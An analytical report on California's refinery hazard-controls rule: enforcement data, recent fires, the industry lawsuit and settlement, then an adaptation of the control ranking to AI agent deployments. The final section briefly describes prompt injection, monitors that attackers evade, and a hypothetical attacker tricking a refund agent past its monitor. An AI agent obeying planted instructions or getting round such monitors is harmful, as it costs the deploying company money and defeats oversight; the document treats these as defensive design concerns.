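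The federal tally may be too low. It has only 12 citations under the rule for 2019, while Trombettas reported 74 violations from that year's refinery inspections, 11 of them serious. Many of the other violations probably came under general workplace safety rules, but the database may also list some refinery citations under individual subsections, which this tally would miss.

Neither source separates citations under subsection (l), which requires the analysis, from those under subsection (x), which covers implementation and refusals. The closest evidence is Trombettas's remark that refineries were doing well at developing their programmes, including those for the hierarchy of controls, but were "still struggling" to implement them. He said planned inspections were finding these violations. He may have meant that recommendations were unfinished, or only that staff weren't following the new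 procedures.

There is no public evidence that Cal/OSHA has ever cited a refinery for wrongly calling a recommendation infeasible, or that the state's appeals board has ruled on such a refusal. Refineries may have good reasons whenever they refuse. Their teams may also avoid recommending anything management would have to refuse, or Cal/OSHA's small inspection unit may prefer to cite violations that are easier to prove. Any dispute may have ended in a settlement, which would not set a precedent for other refineries.

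The rule is less proven as a model than its wording suggests. Another regulator could copy its ban on refusals based only on cost, but would have no ruling to show how strong a second reason must be, and no example of a company that lost after offering a weak one. The duty to document each refusal is safer to copy, because an inspector can enforce it without deciding what "infeasible" means.

### The Martinez refinery fire

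Two fuel plants in Martinez have had serious fires in recent years. The refinery rule covers Martinez Refining Company, a petroleum refinery owned by PBF Energy, but not Marathon's Martinez Renewables, which makes fuel from fats and vegetable oils.

The fire at Martinez Refining Company began on 1 February 2025, after two contract workers doing a routine job loosened the bolts on the wrong flange, a joint between two pieces of pipe. This one was full of hot hydrocarbons. According to the Bay Area Air District's *Incident Report* (2025), the first complaint of an oily smell came at about 10:45 a.m., and the refinery issued its public alert about the fire at 1:49 p.m. The fire and chemical release lasted three days.

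Contra Costa Health commissioned an outside investigation from JEM Advisors. The firm issued its *Independent Incident Investigation/Root Cause Analysis of the Martinez Refining Company LLC* (2025) in May, then revised it after comments from an oversight committee and a public hearing. JEM Advisors blamed human error, inexperience and a lack of supervision, according to KQED's *Massive Martinez Refinery Fire in February Caused by Human Error, Investigation Finds* (2025).

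The inspection Cal/OSHA opened on the day of the fire led to 20 violations and $188,150 in penalties, according to federal enforcement data. Most of those penalties do not seem to be for violations of the refinery rule. The federal tally for all of Martinez Refining Company's inspections up to April 2026 lists 11 citations and $35,835 in penalties under the rule. Even if all of these concerned the fire, they would account for less than a fifth of the $188,150. The amounts could still fall if the company appeals or settles.

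The public findings concern training and supervision, which are procedural safeguards under the rule. They do not cover the ranking of controls. A hazard controls team could still have asked why opening the wrong joint could release hot oil. For example, a refinery can weld the pipe where nobody needs to open a joint, which leaves no bolts to loosen by mistake. Whether welding was feasible here depends on what the flange was for.

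Inspectors had visited the refinery often. The county audited it in 2021, the year Contra Costa Health issued its *Preliminary Determination*. *Final Findings from December 2023 Unannounced Inspection at PBF Martinez Refining Company* (2024) describes an inspection that the county made from 26 December 2023 to 29 January 2024 because of recent incidents and anonymous complaints. Contra Costa Health's *Safety Audit Summary* covers another full audit in the winter of 2024. Cal/OSHA opened its own planned inspection on 9 January 2025, three weeks before the fire. That inspection led to four violations and $1,290 in penalties.

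The inspections may still have prevented accidents, though nobody can count how many. But auditors mostly check whether a refinery has procedures and follows them. They are unlikely to be watching when a crew picks the wrong flange, whereas an inherent safety measure would not depend on an auditor being there.

### The El Segundo explosion

An explosion at Chevron's El Segundo refinery on 2 October 2025 rattled windows in nearby neighbourhoods (Los Angeles Times, *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*). Under the six-month limit, Cal/OSHA had until about 2 April 2026 to issue citations for any violations that ended on the day of the explosion.

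By mid-April, *29 CFR 5189.1* listed 18 citations and $126,860 in penalties under the refinery rule for 2026, already more in penalties than in most full years. Some of these may concern the El Segundo explosion. Chevron has two entries, probably one for each of its California refineries. One shows 17 citations and $135,930 in penalties, and the other shows ten citations and $96,065. Because each entry covers every year since 2018, penalties under the rule for the explosion were probably below $136,000 at that point, although the data can lag.

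These totals do not show whether inspectors examined Chevron's ranking of controls. Under the rule, the ranking also applies after an explosion like this one, whatever Cal/OSHA decides about citations. Chevron had to finish its investigation by early March 2026, and a hazard controls team then has to study each recommendation that came out of it. If the investigation ended on the last permitted day, Chevron has until early September 2027 to complete the work, or longer if it can justify waiting for a turnaround.

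An inspector could test the ranking at El Segundo by comparing this new analysis with the one Chevron should have completed for the same unit by October 2022. If the earlier team listed a measure that would have prevented the explosion but did not recommend it, Cal/OSHA would have good reason to ask whether the measure had been feasible.

### Marathon's replacement workers

Cal/OSHA fined Marathon after the company locked out workers at its Martinez refinery and failed to train all of their replacements properly, exposing the replacements to potentially deadly hazards. *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* (Gross, 2026) reported the fines on 19 November 2026. Members of the United Steelworkers were still picketing the plant in late October.

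The violations do not appear to have involved the control-ranking duty. They concerned training, at a plant the refinery rule does not cover. Cal/OSHA could act under the older standard for chemical facilities, which also requires training.

The same gap mattered after the plant's November 2023 fire. KQED's *Marathon's Martinez Refinery Hit With State Fines Over Fire That Burned Worker* reports that Cal/OSHA cited Marathon for nine violations and proposed $188,000 in penalties. The injured worker, Jerome Serrano, had gone to turn off part of an overheating furnace by hand when a tube ruptured. A hierarchy of hazard controls analysis would have required Marathon to consider ways to protect the furnace without sending a person towards it, but the company had no duty to do one.

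After that fire, the union petitioned the state to extend the refinery rule to such plants. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Petition 601 Adopted Decision* addresses this request.

### What Chevron agreed to in 2017

The best-known safety improvement Cal/OSHA has obtained from a refinery came through negotiation, before the refinery rule took effect. In January 2013, the agency issued Chevron 25 citations and proposed $963,200 in penalties, the most in its history. Oil & Gas Journal's *Cal/OSHA poses record fine for fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery* (2013) reported that Chevron would appeal and disputed the word "willful", the label for violations an employer commits knowingly.

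Cal/OSHA and Chevron settled in July 2017, almost five years after the fire. According to ISHN's *Cal/OSHA, Chevron reach settlement in 2012 Richmond refinery fire* (2017), Chevron agreed to replace all the carbon steel piping that carried corrosive liquids at Richmond with chromium alloy, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and to spend another $5 million on ways to tell operators when equipment needed replacing. It also paid $782,700, the full amount Cal/OSHA originally proposed for the 17 violations in the settlement, plus another $227,300.

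In return, Cal/OSHA withdrew nine of the 17 violations and downgraded five more, leaving only two of the nine wilful ones at their original level. These changes may have mattered more than the penalties to a company facing lawsuits and worried about its reputation.

The settlement gave Chevron's metallurgists more than they had asked for before the fire, since it covered piping across the refinery and not just one line. Cal/OSHA said the replacement went beyond both the existing rules and the coming one. A team applying the new rule might well have recommended the same steel, but it would have had to study each process first, and management could have contested each recommendation. Through the settlement, Cal/OSHA could require all of the replacement at once.

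Another case at Richmond followed the same pattern. After a six-month investigation that took 2,600 inspector hours, Cal/OSHA cited Chevron for ten violations over its pressure relief valves, only one of them serious. Chevron appealed, then agreed to replace every valve's pressure setting or recalculate it using accepted engineering standards, as Trombettas describes. Few companies would do that much work to avoid the penalty for one serious violation.

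Enforcing the ranking through negotiation has drawbacks. Cal/OSHA had unusual leverage after the 2012 fire because it had issued a record fine and wilful citations, and thousands of people had sought treatment. It would have much less leverage over a doubtful refusal at a refinery where nothing had gone wrong. Chevron's workers and neighbours also had to wait nearly five years for the agreement.

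### Penalties and the cost of a redesign

Cal/OSHA's penalties are small compared with what a refinery might save by refusing a major redesign.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Maximum for one serious violation | $25,000 |
| Maximum for one wilful or repeat violation | $158,727 |
| All penalties in the federal tally for the refinery rule, 2018 to April 2026 | About $759,000 |
| Chevron's payment to Cal/OSHA in the 2017 settlement | $1.01 million |
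| Chevron's replacement piping at Richmond | About $15 million |
| Replacing hydrofluoric acid at one refinery | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

A refinery that avoided a $15 million piping job could pay the maximum penalty for 600 serious violations before the fines exceeded its savings. Even the record fine of 2013, $963,200, was small for Chevron, which earned $26.2 billion in 2012, according to ISHN's *Cal/OSHA cites Chevron nearly $1 million for Richmond refinery fire*. At that rate, the company earned the amount of the fine in about 19 minutes.

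The records required by the rule could expose a refinery to the higher maximum penalty for wilful violations. The rule forbids rejecting a redesign solely because of its cost, so a manager who writes that a redesign is too expensive, and gives no other reason, has documented a violation. Cal/OSHA could use that document as evidence that the violation was wilful. Wilfulness is harder to prove if the manager adds a weak second reason, because he can claim he thought it was enough.

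An employer cited for a violation must fix it as well as pay the fine. Section 6430 of the state's Labor Code allows a further penalty of up to $15,000 for each day the violation remains unfixed after the deadline. At the full rate, that comes to about $5.5 million a year, which would exceed the cost of Chevron's piping in less than three years. The penalty would take 55 years to reach $300 million, so it would put far less pressure on a refinery that refused to replace its hydrofluoric acid.

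Daily penalties also depend on Cal/OSHA checking that the employer has done the work. The California State Auditor found that the inspection files it reviewed often lacked evidence of this. Cal/OSHA also often failed to document a clear reason for reducing fines in negotiations.

Other agencies can impose much larger penalties. A court ordered Martinez Refining Company to pay $10 million over air pollution and other violations between 2020 and 2024, according to CBS News' *Bay Area refinery to pay $10 million penalty*. This one plant's penalty is about 13 times the total in the federal tally for the refinery rule, and it does not cover the February 2025 fire. The judgment also requires the company to change how it starts up and shuts down one of its main units.

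A refiner's strongest financial reason to accept a redesign is probably that it might prevent a severe accident, which would cost the company far more than any likely fine. But a manager who thinks an accident is very unlikely will give that cost little weight.

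## The industry's lawsuit and the dispute over a fixed order of controls

On 9 July 2019, 21 months after the refinery rule and its companion rule took effect, WSPA sued the state over both rules in two courts. In the federal suit, WSPA argued that the rules interfered with collective bargaining, which the National Labor Relations Act governs, by letting unions choose who takes part in safety studies. The state suit covered much more, including the hierarchy of hazard controls analysis. The United Steelworkers, the union representing most of the state's refinery workers, joined both cases on the state's side.

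### What the refiners objected to

California's Administrative Procedure Act requires a regulation to be easy to understand for the people it affects. The agency must also show, with substantial evidence, that each provision is reasonably necessary. The Western States Petroleum Association, in *WSPA's Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019), asked the Sacramento court to strike down parts of both rules for failing these tests.

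Some of WSPA's objections were about vagueness. It argued that the rules do not define "achieved in practice" or "related industrial sectors", so teams would apparently have to search the world's literature for known measures and then guess which ones counted. The criticism of the wording is fair, since an inspector would also struggle to tell when a team had searched enough. But defining the terms would fix this, so the criticism does not show that the search is unnecessary.

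WSPA also objected to the definition of a major change, which triggers a new hazard controls analysis. Read literally, the definition might cover replacing one pipe flange. Cal OES had said during the rulemaking that it did not, but according to WSPA the Standards Board gave no substantive answer. The two rules also defined the term differently, so an alteration could be major under only one of them.

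WSPA also cited the wide variation in refiners' estimates in the RAND cost study as evidence that the rule was vague. The researchers had deliberately not explained the draft to the refiners, which supports WSPA's point to some extent, but the refiners were reading a preliminary draft and not the final rule.

The most far-reaching objection was to the ranking itself. WSPA wrote that a refiner may need to choose a lower-ranked control for one hazard to get "greater overall protection", and that the rules lack guidance on how to balance hazards against each other. It added that the agencies had called the rules performance-based, meaning that they set a goal and let each refinery decide how to reach it, yet had dictated the order of a team's recommendations. The rule is partly prescriptive and partly performance-based, because it fixes the order but lets the team choose the equipment. We cannot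 judge from that classification whether the order makes refineries safer.

WSPA complained that refiners must adopt a team's recommendations "with only limited exceptions", but it did not list the word "feasible" or the ban on refusals based only on cost among the terms it found unclear.

### The 2024 settlement

The two sides settled before either court had decided whether the rules were valid. The latest date on the signature pages of the *Settlement Agreement* is 13 September 2024. Four days later, WSPA asked the state court to dismiss its case, and the federal court dismissed the other case on 24 September. Both dismissals left WSPA free to bring its claims again.

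Cal/OSHA agreed on the exact wording of amendments to the refinery rule and promised to propose and support them. The Standards Board agreed to vote within a year of publishing the proposal, but did not promise to approve it. CalEPA, which had taken over the companion rule, agreed to propose similar amendments to it, without guaranteeing the final text.

If the agencies adopted the agreed wording, WSPA would give up its right to challenge the amended provisions. If they did not, it could sue again, and the agreement paused any legal time limit for doing so until September 2028, four years after the agreement took effect. This gave the agencies a strong reason to adopt the text unchanged, even if public comments revealed problems with it.

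The United Steelworkers was a party to both lawsuits but not to the settlement, which would change how its members take part in safety studies. It had to make its case later, in the public process. Cal/OSHA convened an advisory committee in January 2025, and the California Department of Industrial Relations accepted public comments from 28 November 2025 until a hearing on 15 January 2026.

The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board explained in 2025 why it did not leave the rule unchanged. It expected WSPA to sue again, which could endanger the whole rule, and it feared that refineries facing citations might use the same arguments in their defense. These reasons concern legal risk and do not show that the amendments would make refineries safer, although the Board also said that clearer wording would help make them safer.

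### What the amendments would have changed

The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* would have loosened most of the provisions it touched and tightened one.

| Subject | 2017 refinery rule | Proposed amendment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substances covered | Flammable, toxic or reactive substances in any quantity | The same substances, but only above set quantities | Looser |
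| Major change | A new process, equipment or hazardous material, operation outside safe limits, or any alteration that creates or worsens a hazard | A new process, or another change that takes operations outside established safe limits | Looser |
| Search for known measures | Must include measures achieved in practice, and those that agencies have required or recommended | May include them | Somewhat looser |
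| Choice of measures | Recommendations in ranked order | The same order, but the team selects what is most effective "in the team's judgment" | Probably looser |
| Hazard controls report | Reasons for the measures the team recommends | Also reasons for some measures it leaves out | Tighter |
| Employees on study teams | A union may choose them | The refinery's written participation plan determines how to choose them | Looser |

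The proposed amendments would have kept all five steps of the ranked list in the same order. The team would still have had to eliminate and reduce hazards "to the greatest extent feasible" with inherent safety measures before turning to safeguards. The amendments also did not change subsection (x), so management's duty to carry out recommendations would have stayed the same.

A new sentence just before the list would have required the team to consider every hazard a measure might affect, and to select the measures it judged "most effective at reducing all such process safety hazards". The difficulty is that this leaves unclear what a team should do if those measures are not the ones ranked highest.

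On a narrow reading, the team would use its judgement only to choose between measures of the same rank, such as two second order measures. Another part of the rule, which the proposal would not have changed, supports this reading. It specifies that first order measures "are considered to be most effective" and procedural safeguards least effective. If the new sentence used "most effective" in the same sense, the team would still have to start with first order measures.

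On a broader reading, the team could recommend a well-designed alarm instead of a feasible redesign if it thought the alarm would work better. The Standards Board's explanation favours this reading. The Board presented the sentence as a response to refiners who said a prescribed order stopped them from choosing the measures best suited to a process, and wrote that the change would give the team discretion. A refinery accused of ignoring the ranking would have quoted that explanation in its defence.

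Even on the broader reading, the discretion would have belonged to the study team, not to management. That is some protection, but managers choose most of the team. Cal/OSHA would also have found it harder to prove a violation. It now has to show that the team left out a feasible inherent measure. Under the amendment, it might also have had to show that the team did not believe, or could not reasonably have believed, that its choice was the most effective.

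The new definition of a major change might have mattered just as much, because a team ranks controls only when an analysis is required. A major change triggers duties in four parts of the rule, including the hazard controls analysis. If a refinery raises the temperature of a carbon steel line and the line corrodes faster, the 2017 text counts this as a major change because it worsens a hazard. The amendment would have counted it only if the new temperature were outside the line's established safe limits, which the refinery's own engineers normally set. A refinery could have raised the temperature several times within those limits without doing an analysis until the next five-year update.

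The amendment on searching for known measures is harder to assess. The Standards Board insisted that it did not narrow the search, because a team would still have to document all "relevant, publicly available information". That may be literally correct, but inspectors would have lost a specific requirement to enforce. Today, a team that ignores a substitute another refinery has used for years breaks an express requirement. Under the amendment, Cal/OSHA would first have had to argue that the information was relevant. The Board could instead have defined "achieved in practice", which would have answered the complaint about vagueness and kept the requirement.

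The duty to explain omissions would have filled one of the larger gaps in the rule, which now lets a team drop a measure without giving a reason. But the clause refers to measures that the team analysed and "identified pursuant to subsection (l)(4)(D)", the search of public information. The full list of possible measures comes from a different paragraph, (l)(4)(C), so a refinery could have argued that it did not have to explain dropping a redesign its own engineers had thought of. The agreed text for the companion rule avoids this problem by referring to a paragraph that covers both the full list and the public search.

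The amendments on employees would have affected the ranking indirectly. A hazard controls team would still have needed an operator who works on the process, but a union would no longer have had an express right to select that person. The refinery writes the participation plan and must consult employees, but it does not need their agreement. Employee representatives would also have had to be qualified employees who work on site. The Board reasoned that such people know the daily procedures best, which is probably true. But the change would have excluded union specialists from elsewhere, who may know about accidents and redesigns at other refineries.

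### Whether a fixed order can reduce safety

The case against a fixed order is partly about law, but the safety argument can stand without the lawsuit. It has four premises:

1. A measure that removes or reduces one hazard can create or worsen another.
2. The team must work down the ranking separately for each hazard.
3. The team may therefore have to recommend a high-ranking measure that adds more danger elsewhere than a lower-ranking measure would leave in place.
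4. Management must carry out that recommendation, because the grounds for refusal do not expressly include a net loss of safety.

If all four are true, a fixed order can make a refinery less safe than one where the team is free to choose.

For example, suppose a chemical causes an expected 10 units of harm a year. An automatic shut-off would reduce that to 2. Replacing the chemical would eliminate that harm, but the replacement is flammable and would add 5 units of expected harm from fires. The ranking favours the replacement, so the refinery would end up with 5 units of expected harm instead of 2.

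The first premise is true. Chevron resisted using stainless steel at Richmond because chlorides can crack it, even though it withstands sulfur corrosion well. The second is a fair reading of the rule, which calls for recommendations "for each process safety hazard". A team is free to consider how its measures affect each other, but the 2017 text does not require it to.

The third premise leaves out the word "feasible". The team has to recommend an inherent measure only if it is feasible, and the definition of that word includes health and safety. A defender of the rule can say that a replacement that makes the refinery more dangerous is not feasible, so the team need not recommend it. The fourth premise has the same problem, because management can refuse an infeasible recommendation. Nelmida's answer to WSPA's 2020 petition relied on this power to refuse.

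This reply works well when the added danger is severe, such as a flammable liquid beside a furnace, but it is less convincing in a close case. The definition depends on whether a refinery can accomplish a measure "in a successful manner", and a refinery can usually install a replacement that leaves it slightly more dangerous overall. I think the more sensible interpretation is that a safety measure that reduces safety has not succeeded, but the rule does not spell this out, and a cautious team might not rely on it. The rule therefore need not force a refinery to become less safe, but WSPA's complaint remains partly valid because the rule is unclear on this point.

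The invented example is also incomplete. It compares a shut-off system designed for the old chemical with a replacement that has no new safeguards. If sprinklers and better ventilation cut the fire harm from 5 units to 1, replacing the chemical becomes the better choice. The 2017 rule encourages this fuller comparison because it treats a replacement that adds a hazard as a major change, which needs its own analysis. Under the amended definition, adding a hazard would no longer have made the replacement a major change if it stayed within safe operating limits. The new instruction to consider every affected hazard would have partly made up for this, but not for changes that were never sent to a team for analysis.

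Supporters of the fixed order can also point to Richmond, where Chevron's hazard analysis team and planners settled for the existing pipe because they were free to. A rule that defers to a team's judgement could allow the same choices again.

This is a good argument against the broader reading of the amendment, but Richmond is not an example of conflicting hazards. Chevron kept the carbon steel because its staff trusted misleading measurements, not because chromium steel would have introduced a worse danger. The planners who refused better steel were also not a hazard controls team, and even the amended rule would have limited management's power to refuse such a team's recommendation. So Richmond does not disprove the first premise. It shows that people who are free to choose a weaker control may do so for reasons unrelated to a trade-off between hazards, and may sincerely think the choice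 is safe.

The two concerns are compatible. A better amendment would have kept the ranking as the default and let a team depart from it only by showing in writing that the higher-ranked measure would leave more total danger, even with reasonable safeguards on both options. That would cover the case WSPA describes, while a team that simply preferred an alarm would still have to justify that choice. WSPA's argument supports an exception for conflicting hazards, but the sentence proposed in the settlement went further because it had no such condition.

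### Two agencies, two outcomes

CalEPA finalised its amendments to the companion rule in 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the amendments change how workers take part in safety decisions and how refineries review hazards. Nick Plurkowski, a leader of a Bay Area local of the United Steelworkers, complained about "how quickly CalEPA folded".

The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Agenda* (2026) listed the refinery rule amendments for adoption at a meeting in Truckee on 17 September. Gruenberg (2026), in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans*, reported that the Board rejected them unanimously. He dated the vote to 18 September, but the scheduled meeting date makes the 17th more likely. The Board published the agenda before the meeting, so it does not confirm the result.

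Gruenberg wrote for People's World, a labour publication, and quoted only opponents of the amendments. He gave no board member's reasons, so it is unclear whether members objected to the discretion over the ranking, the limits on employee participation or something else. His account focuses on participation and overstates the proposed limits. He wrote that the settlement would "bar union reps or other workers" from safety reviews, but the text kept employees on the teams and restricted who could represent them.

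Union supporters had meanwhile tried to prevent the Standards Board from changing the participation rules. Senate Bill 966, by State Senator Lena Gonzalez, would have written into the Labor Code the existing rights to take part in safety studies, refuse dangerous work and report hazards anonymously. The Office of Senator Lena Gonzalez, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), warned that the Board's amendments would weaken protections developed after a history of disasters. The bill did not include the ranking of controls or the duty to implement recommendations, so even if it had passed, the Board could still have given teams more discretion over the order of controls.

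The Senate passed the bill 30 to 9 on 27 May 2026, and two Assembly committees approved it. On 31 August, Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file (CalMatters, *SB 966*, 2026). California's constitution prevents the legislature from passing most bills after that date in an even-numbered year, so supporters would have to start again in a new session.

WSPA opposed the bill because it would have preserved the union's right to select team members, which the settlement was meant to replace. The governor's Department of Finance also opposed it. The *Department of Finance Bill Analysis* (2026) put the one-time cost of writing the regulations at $105,000, while the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated $300,000 to $400,000. The committee also warned that the state might have to pay for more litigation if the bill conflicted with the settlement, but did not estimate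 that cost.

The Standards Board's vote revives the same risk. WSPA told legislators that it could renew its litigation if the agencies did not adopt the agreed changes. The September agenda lists both 2019 cases as pending litigation for the Board to discuss in private. The courts had dismissed those cases two years earlier, so the listing is not evidence that WSPA has sued again. The agreement's waiver seems to depend on both agencies adopting the agreed text, so WSPA could be free to challenge the companion rule as well.

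In a new case, WSPA could quote the Board's own 2025 statement that the amendments were "necessary" to clarify the rule. The state could answer that the settlement expressly admitted nothing, and that a rule can benefit from clarification and still be lawful. A court that accepted the argument against a fixed order could strike out the ranking, which the settlement would have kept. The Board's vote therefore preserves the 2017 text for now, but it leaves in place a risk that the Board had earlier considered too high.

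The two rules probably differ more now than when WSPA complained that they were inconsistent. If CalEPA adopted the wording it had agreed to propose, raising a line's temperature within safe limits in a way that worsens corrosion is a major change under the refinery rule but not under the companion rule. The companion rule would also no longer include the phrase "achieved in practice", and would let the team select the measures it judged most effective. The team would have to explain every analysed measure it left out, which the refinery rule still does not require.

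A refinery must comply with both rules, and most of its processes can endanger both workers and neighbours. If it does one study to satisfy both rules, the stricter provision governs each step. The refinery rule would require the study team to search for measures achieved in practice and follow the ranking, and the companion rule would require it to explain any omissions. Refiners could therefore face a heavier duty than either the 2017 rules or the settlement would have imposed, at least until WSPA wins a new case or the Standards Board changes its position.

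## Ranking the controls on an AI deployment

An AI deployer uses an AI system in its own operations or services, while a developer builds or trains the system. A deployer faces choices much like those of a refinery's study team. The deployer can keep AI out of a dangerous task, give the system less power, or leave its power in place and add monitors and human reviewers. California's five ranks, which run from eliminating a hazard down to written procedures, suggest an order for considering these options.

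The order of the controls matters most for AI agents, which can plan and act without a person approving each action. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead a customer, but an agent connected to a payment system can also give away the company's money.

### Earlier rankings

Many workplaces already rank their controls. The general ranking, in *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the U.S. institute for workplace safety research, puts personal protective equipment at the bottom. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) describes this ranking as one version of a flexible idea that professionals can adapt to any workplace. California's refinery rule is a better starting point for AI because its passive and active safeguards have obvious AI counterparts, while protective equipment does not.

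The closest existing proposal for AI is in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide that puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The paper orders AI measures by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider ecosystem. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data comes first because it is the closest to inherently safe design.

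That order suits developers better than deployers, since a company that rents a model usually can't change what the model learned. It can also put a weaker measure above a stronger one. Training a model to refuse improper refunds acts on the model, so it ranks above a spending limit in the payment system. But a customer might still get the model to approve an improper refund, while the spending limit holds whatever the model does. Ziosi and colleagues themselves doubt that measures at the data and model levels are reliable enough to justify their high rank.

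Two other schemes number their controls but don't rank them as California's rule does. *Out of Control* (2025) arranges controls in layers, from hardware at layer 1 to society at layer 10, to show where each one acts. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, assigns levels to the controls in its guidance on agents, and puts both a filter for malicious input and fetching web results through a structured interface instead of scraping pages at Level 0. California's rule would probably put the structured interface higher, because it reduces the agent's exposure to malicious pages, while the filter has to recognise malicious input.

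The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends at least one measure that would fit each of California's ranks, but does not rank the measures. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of those agencies, came closer to a ranking in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He advised designers to rely more on fixed limits outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it.

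The table below sorts a deployer's measures into California's five ranks. This adaptation is original, as none of these sources does the same, though most of the measures are common advice.

| Rank in the refinery rule | Equivalent for an AI deployer | Example for a customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| First order inherent safety | Do the task without AI, or withhold the capability or access that creates the hazard | The agent answers questions but cannot pay anyone |
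| Second order inherent safety | Use a narrower model, fewer permissions or smaller limits | The agent can refund recent orders only, up to $50 each |
| Passive safeguard | Isolate the system in a way that needs no detection | Each conversation runs separately, with no route to other customers' records |
| Active safeguard | Add monitors, filters and automatic stops | Software holds any refund that looks unusual |
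| Procedural safeguard | Rely on human review, policies and training | An employee checks a sample of refunds every day |

### What belongs in each rank

The simplest way to eliminate a hazard is to stop doing the task. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that organisations consider dropping low-value processes before handing them to an agent. A company could also use ordinary software. If many refund requests concern late parcels, a short program can pay a fixed amount whenever the tracking record shows a late delivery, and a customer's arguments cannot change the result. Similarly, David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the security risk that remains after every precaution, it may not be a good use for a language model.

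Second order measures keep the agent but give it less power. The main principle is what security engineers call least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. As an example of too much access, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists excess permissions first among eight hazardous conditions for an AI system. A deployer can also limit how long access lasts by using credentials that expire when the job is done.

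Isolation is the nearest equivalent of a dike. Like a dike, it works without a person or program having to recognise that something is wrong, which is the property that matters for the ranking. The Australian guidance recommends running agents where they cannot write to the logs, so that an agent cannot alter the record of its own actions. The comparison is a little loose, because isolation on a computer is itself software and can contain mistakes.

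Active safeguards have to recognise a problem before they can act on it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring mainly detects problems, and reduces risk only if an alert leads to a timely response. Detection is hard when someone is trying to deceive the system. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in text the model will read, such as an email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters for malicious input do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting them is about as difficult as spotting a lie.

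Human approval belongs in the lowest rank, even though agencies strongly recommend it for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. Software can force the agent to wait for an answer, but the protection still depends on an employee, who may be tired, reading the request properly. The Australian Signals Directorate sensibly adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

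Written instructions to the agent seem to belong there too, although no person carries them out. An instruction never to refund more than $50 works only as long as the model follows it. If the payment system refuses larger refunds from the agent's account, the limit no longer depends on the model and counts as a second order measure. A deployer's records would therefore have to show both the size of a limit and where it is enforced.

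The rank of a check in the payment system is open to argument, as it is for chromium steel. A refinery could reasonably object that the check is an add-on device, which California does not count as inherent safety. The objection has some force if the agent could pay any amount and a separate program blocks the large payments. It is weaker if the company gives the agent only $50 vouchers to hand out, because then there is no larger payment to block.

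### A refund agent that makes mistakes

A hypothetical company's customer-service agent handles 20,000 refund requests a day and wrongly pays 0.2 percent of them, or 40 a day. The average wrong payment is $150, so the company loses $6,000 a day.

These losses can occur even when the customer is honest. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for software developers, warns that an agent may offer a refund it shouldn't because it misunderstood a request or the request was ambiguous.

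The company could take away the agent's power to pay, so that the agent gathers the facts and an employee issues the refund. The agent would then make no wrong payments itself. But if an employee needs two minutes for each request, the company needs about 667 hours of work a day, or 83 people working eight-hour shifts. Managers would be tempted to let the agent recommend a decision and have a much smaller staff click "approve". If the staff approve nearly everything, the nominal first order measure would work as a procedural one, and most of the 40 wrong refunds would still go out.

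A $50 cap on each refund limits the loss to $2,000 a day if the number of wrong payments stays at 40. A customer who wants $150 might ask three times, so the cap should apply to the whole order rather than to each request.

A monitor that catches 90 percent of wrong refunds stops 36 of the 40. The remaining four cost about $600 a day, $1,400 less than the loss under the cap. The company loses $6,000 on any day the monitor does not work at all, but the average daily loss with the monitor would reach the cap's $2,000 only if it failed on about 26 percent of days.

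That calculation treats the errors as accidents. To explain why deployers should not treat them that way, OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service worker, human or AI, who can issue refunds. Some customers will try to mislead the worker and some will succeed, so companies set fixed limits on refunds to reduce their losses.

Suppose an attacker finds a trick that misleads the agent and gets past the monitor, and uses it to obtain 1,000 refunds in a day, averaging $500 each. The table compares that day with an ordinary one.

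| Measure | Loss on an ordinary day | Loss on the day of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added control | $6,000 | $500,000 |
| Agent has no power to pay | $0 paid by the agent | $0 paid by the agent |
| $50 cap | Up to $2,000 | Up to $50,000 |
| Monitor that normally catches 90 percent | About $600 | $500,000 |
| Cap and monitor together | Up to $200 | Up to $50,000 |

On the day of the attack, the cap saves $450,000 compared with the monitor. The monitor is $1,400 cheaper on each ordinary day, so it takes about 321 ordinary days to make up that difference. If the company expects one such attack a year, the monitor alone is still slightly cheaper, at about $718,000 a year against $778,000 for the cap. With two attacks a year, the monitor alone costs about $1.22 million and the cap about $826,000.

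The cap does not limit the number of wrong payments. If the attacker obtained 10,000 refunds instead of 1,000, the company would lose up to $500,000 even with the cap. A daily limit on total refunds would help, but it has to leave room for honest customers' refunds, so it would probably be high.

### Whether rank should decide

The company cannot choose between the cap and the monitor on expected loss alone, because it does not know how often such an attack will happen. A new agent has no history, and attackers may adapt once it has one. The cap ranks first regardless of how often attacks happen, because it keeps each payment small even if the agent and the monitor both fail.

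Under California's rule, the company would set the cap and also run the monitor, because safeguards are added to inherent safety measures and don't replace them. Together they cut the ordinary loss to $200 a day or less, and the cap still limits each payment if the monitor fails. WorkSafeBC, the workplace safety agency in British Columbia, similarly lists controls in order of effectiveness but tells employers to consider all of them, because they often work best together. It gives the example of firefighters, who can't eliminate the danger because they have to enter burning buildings.

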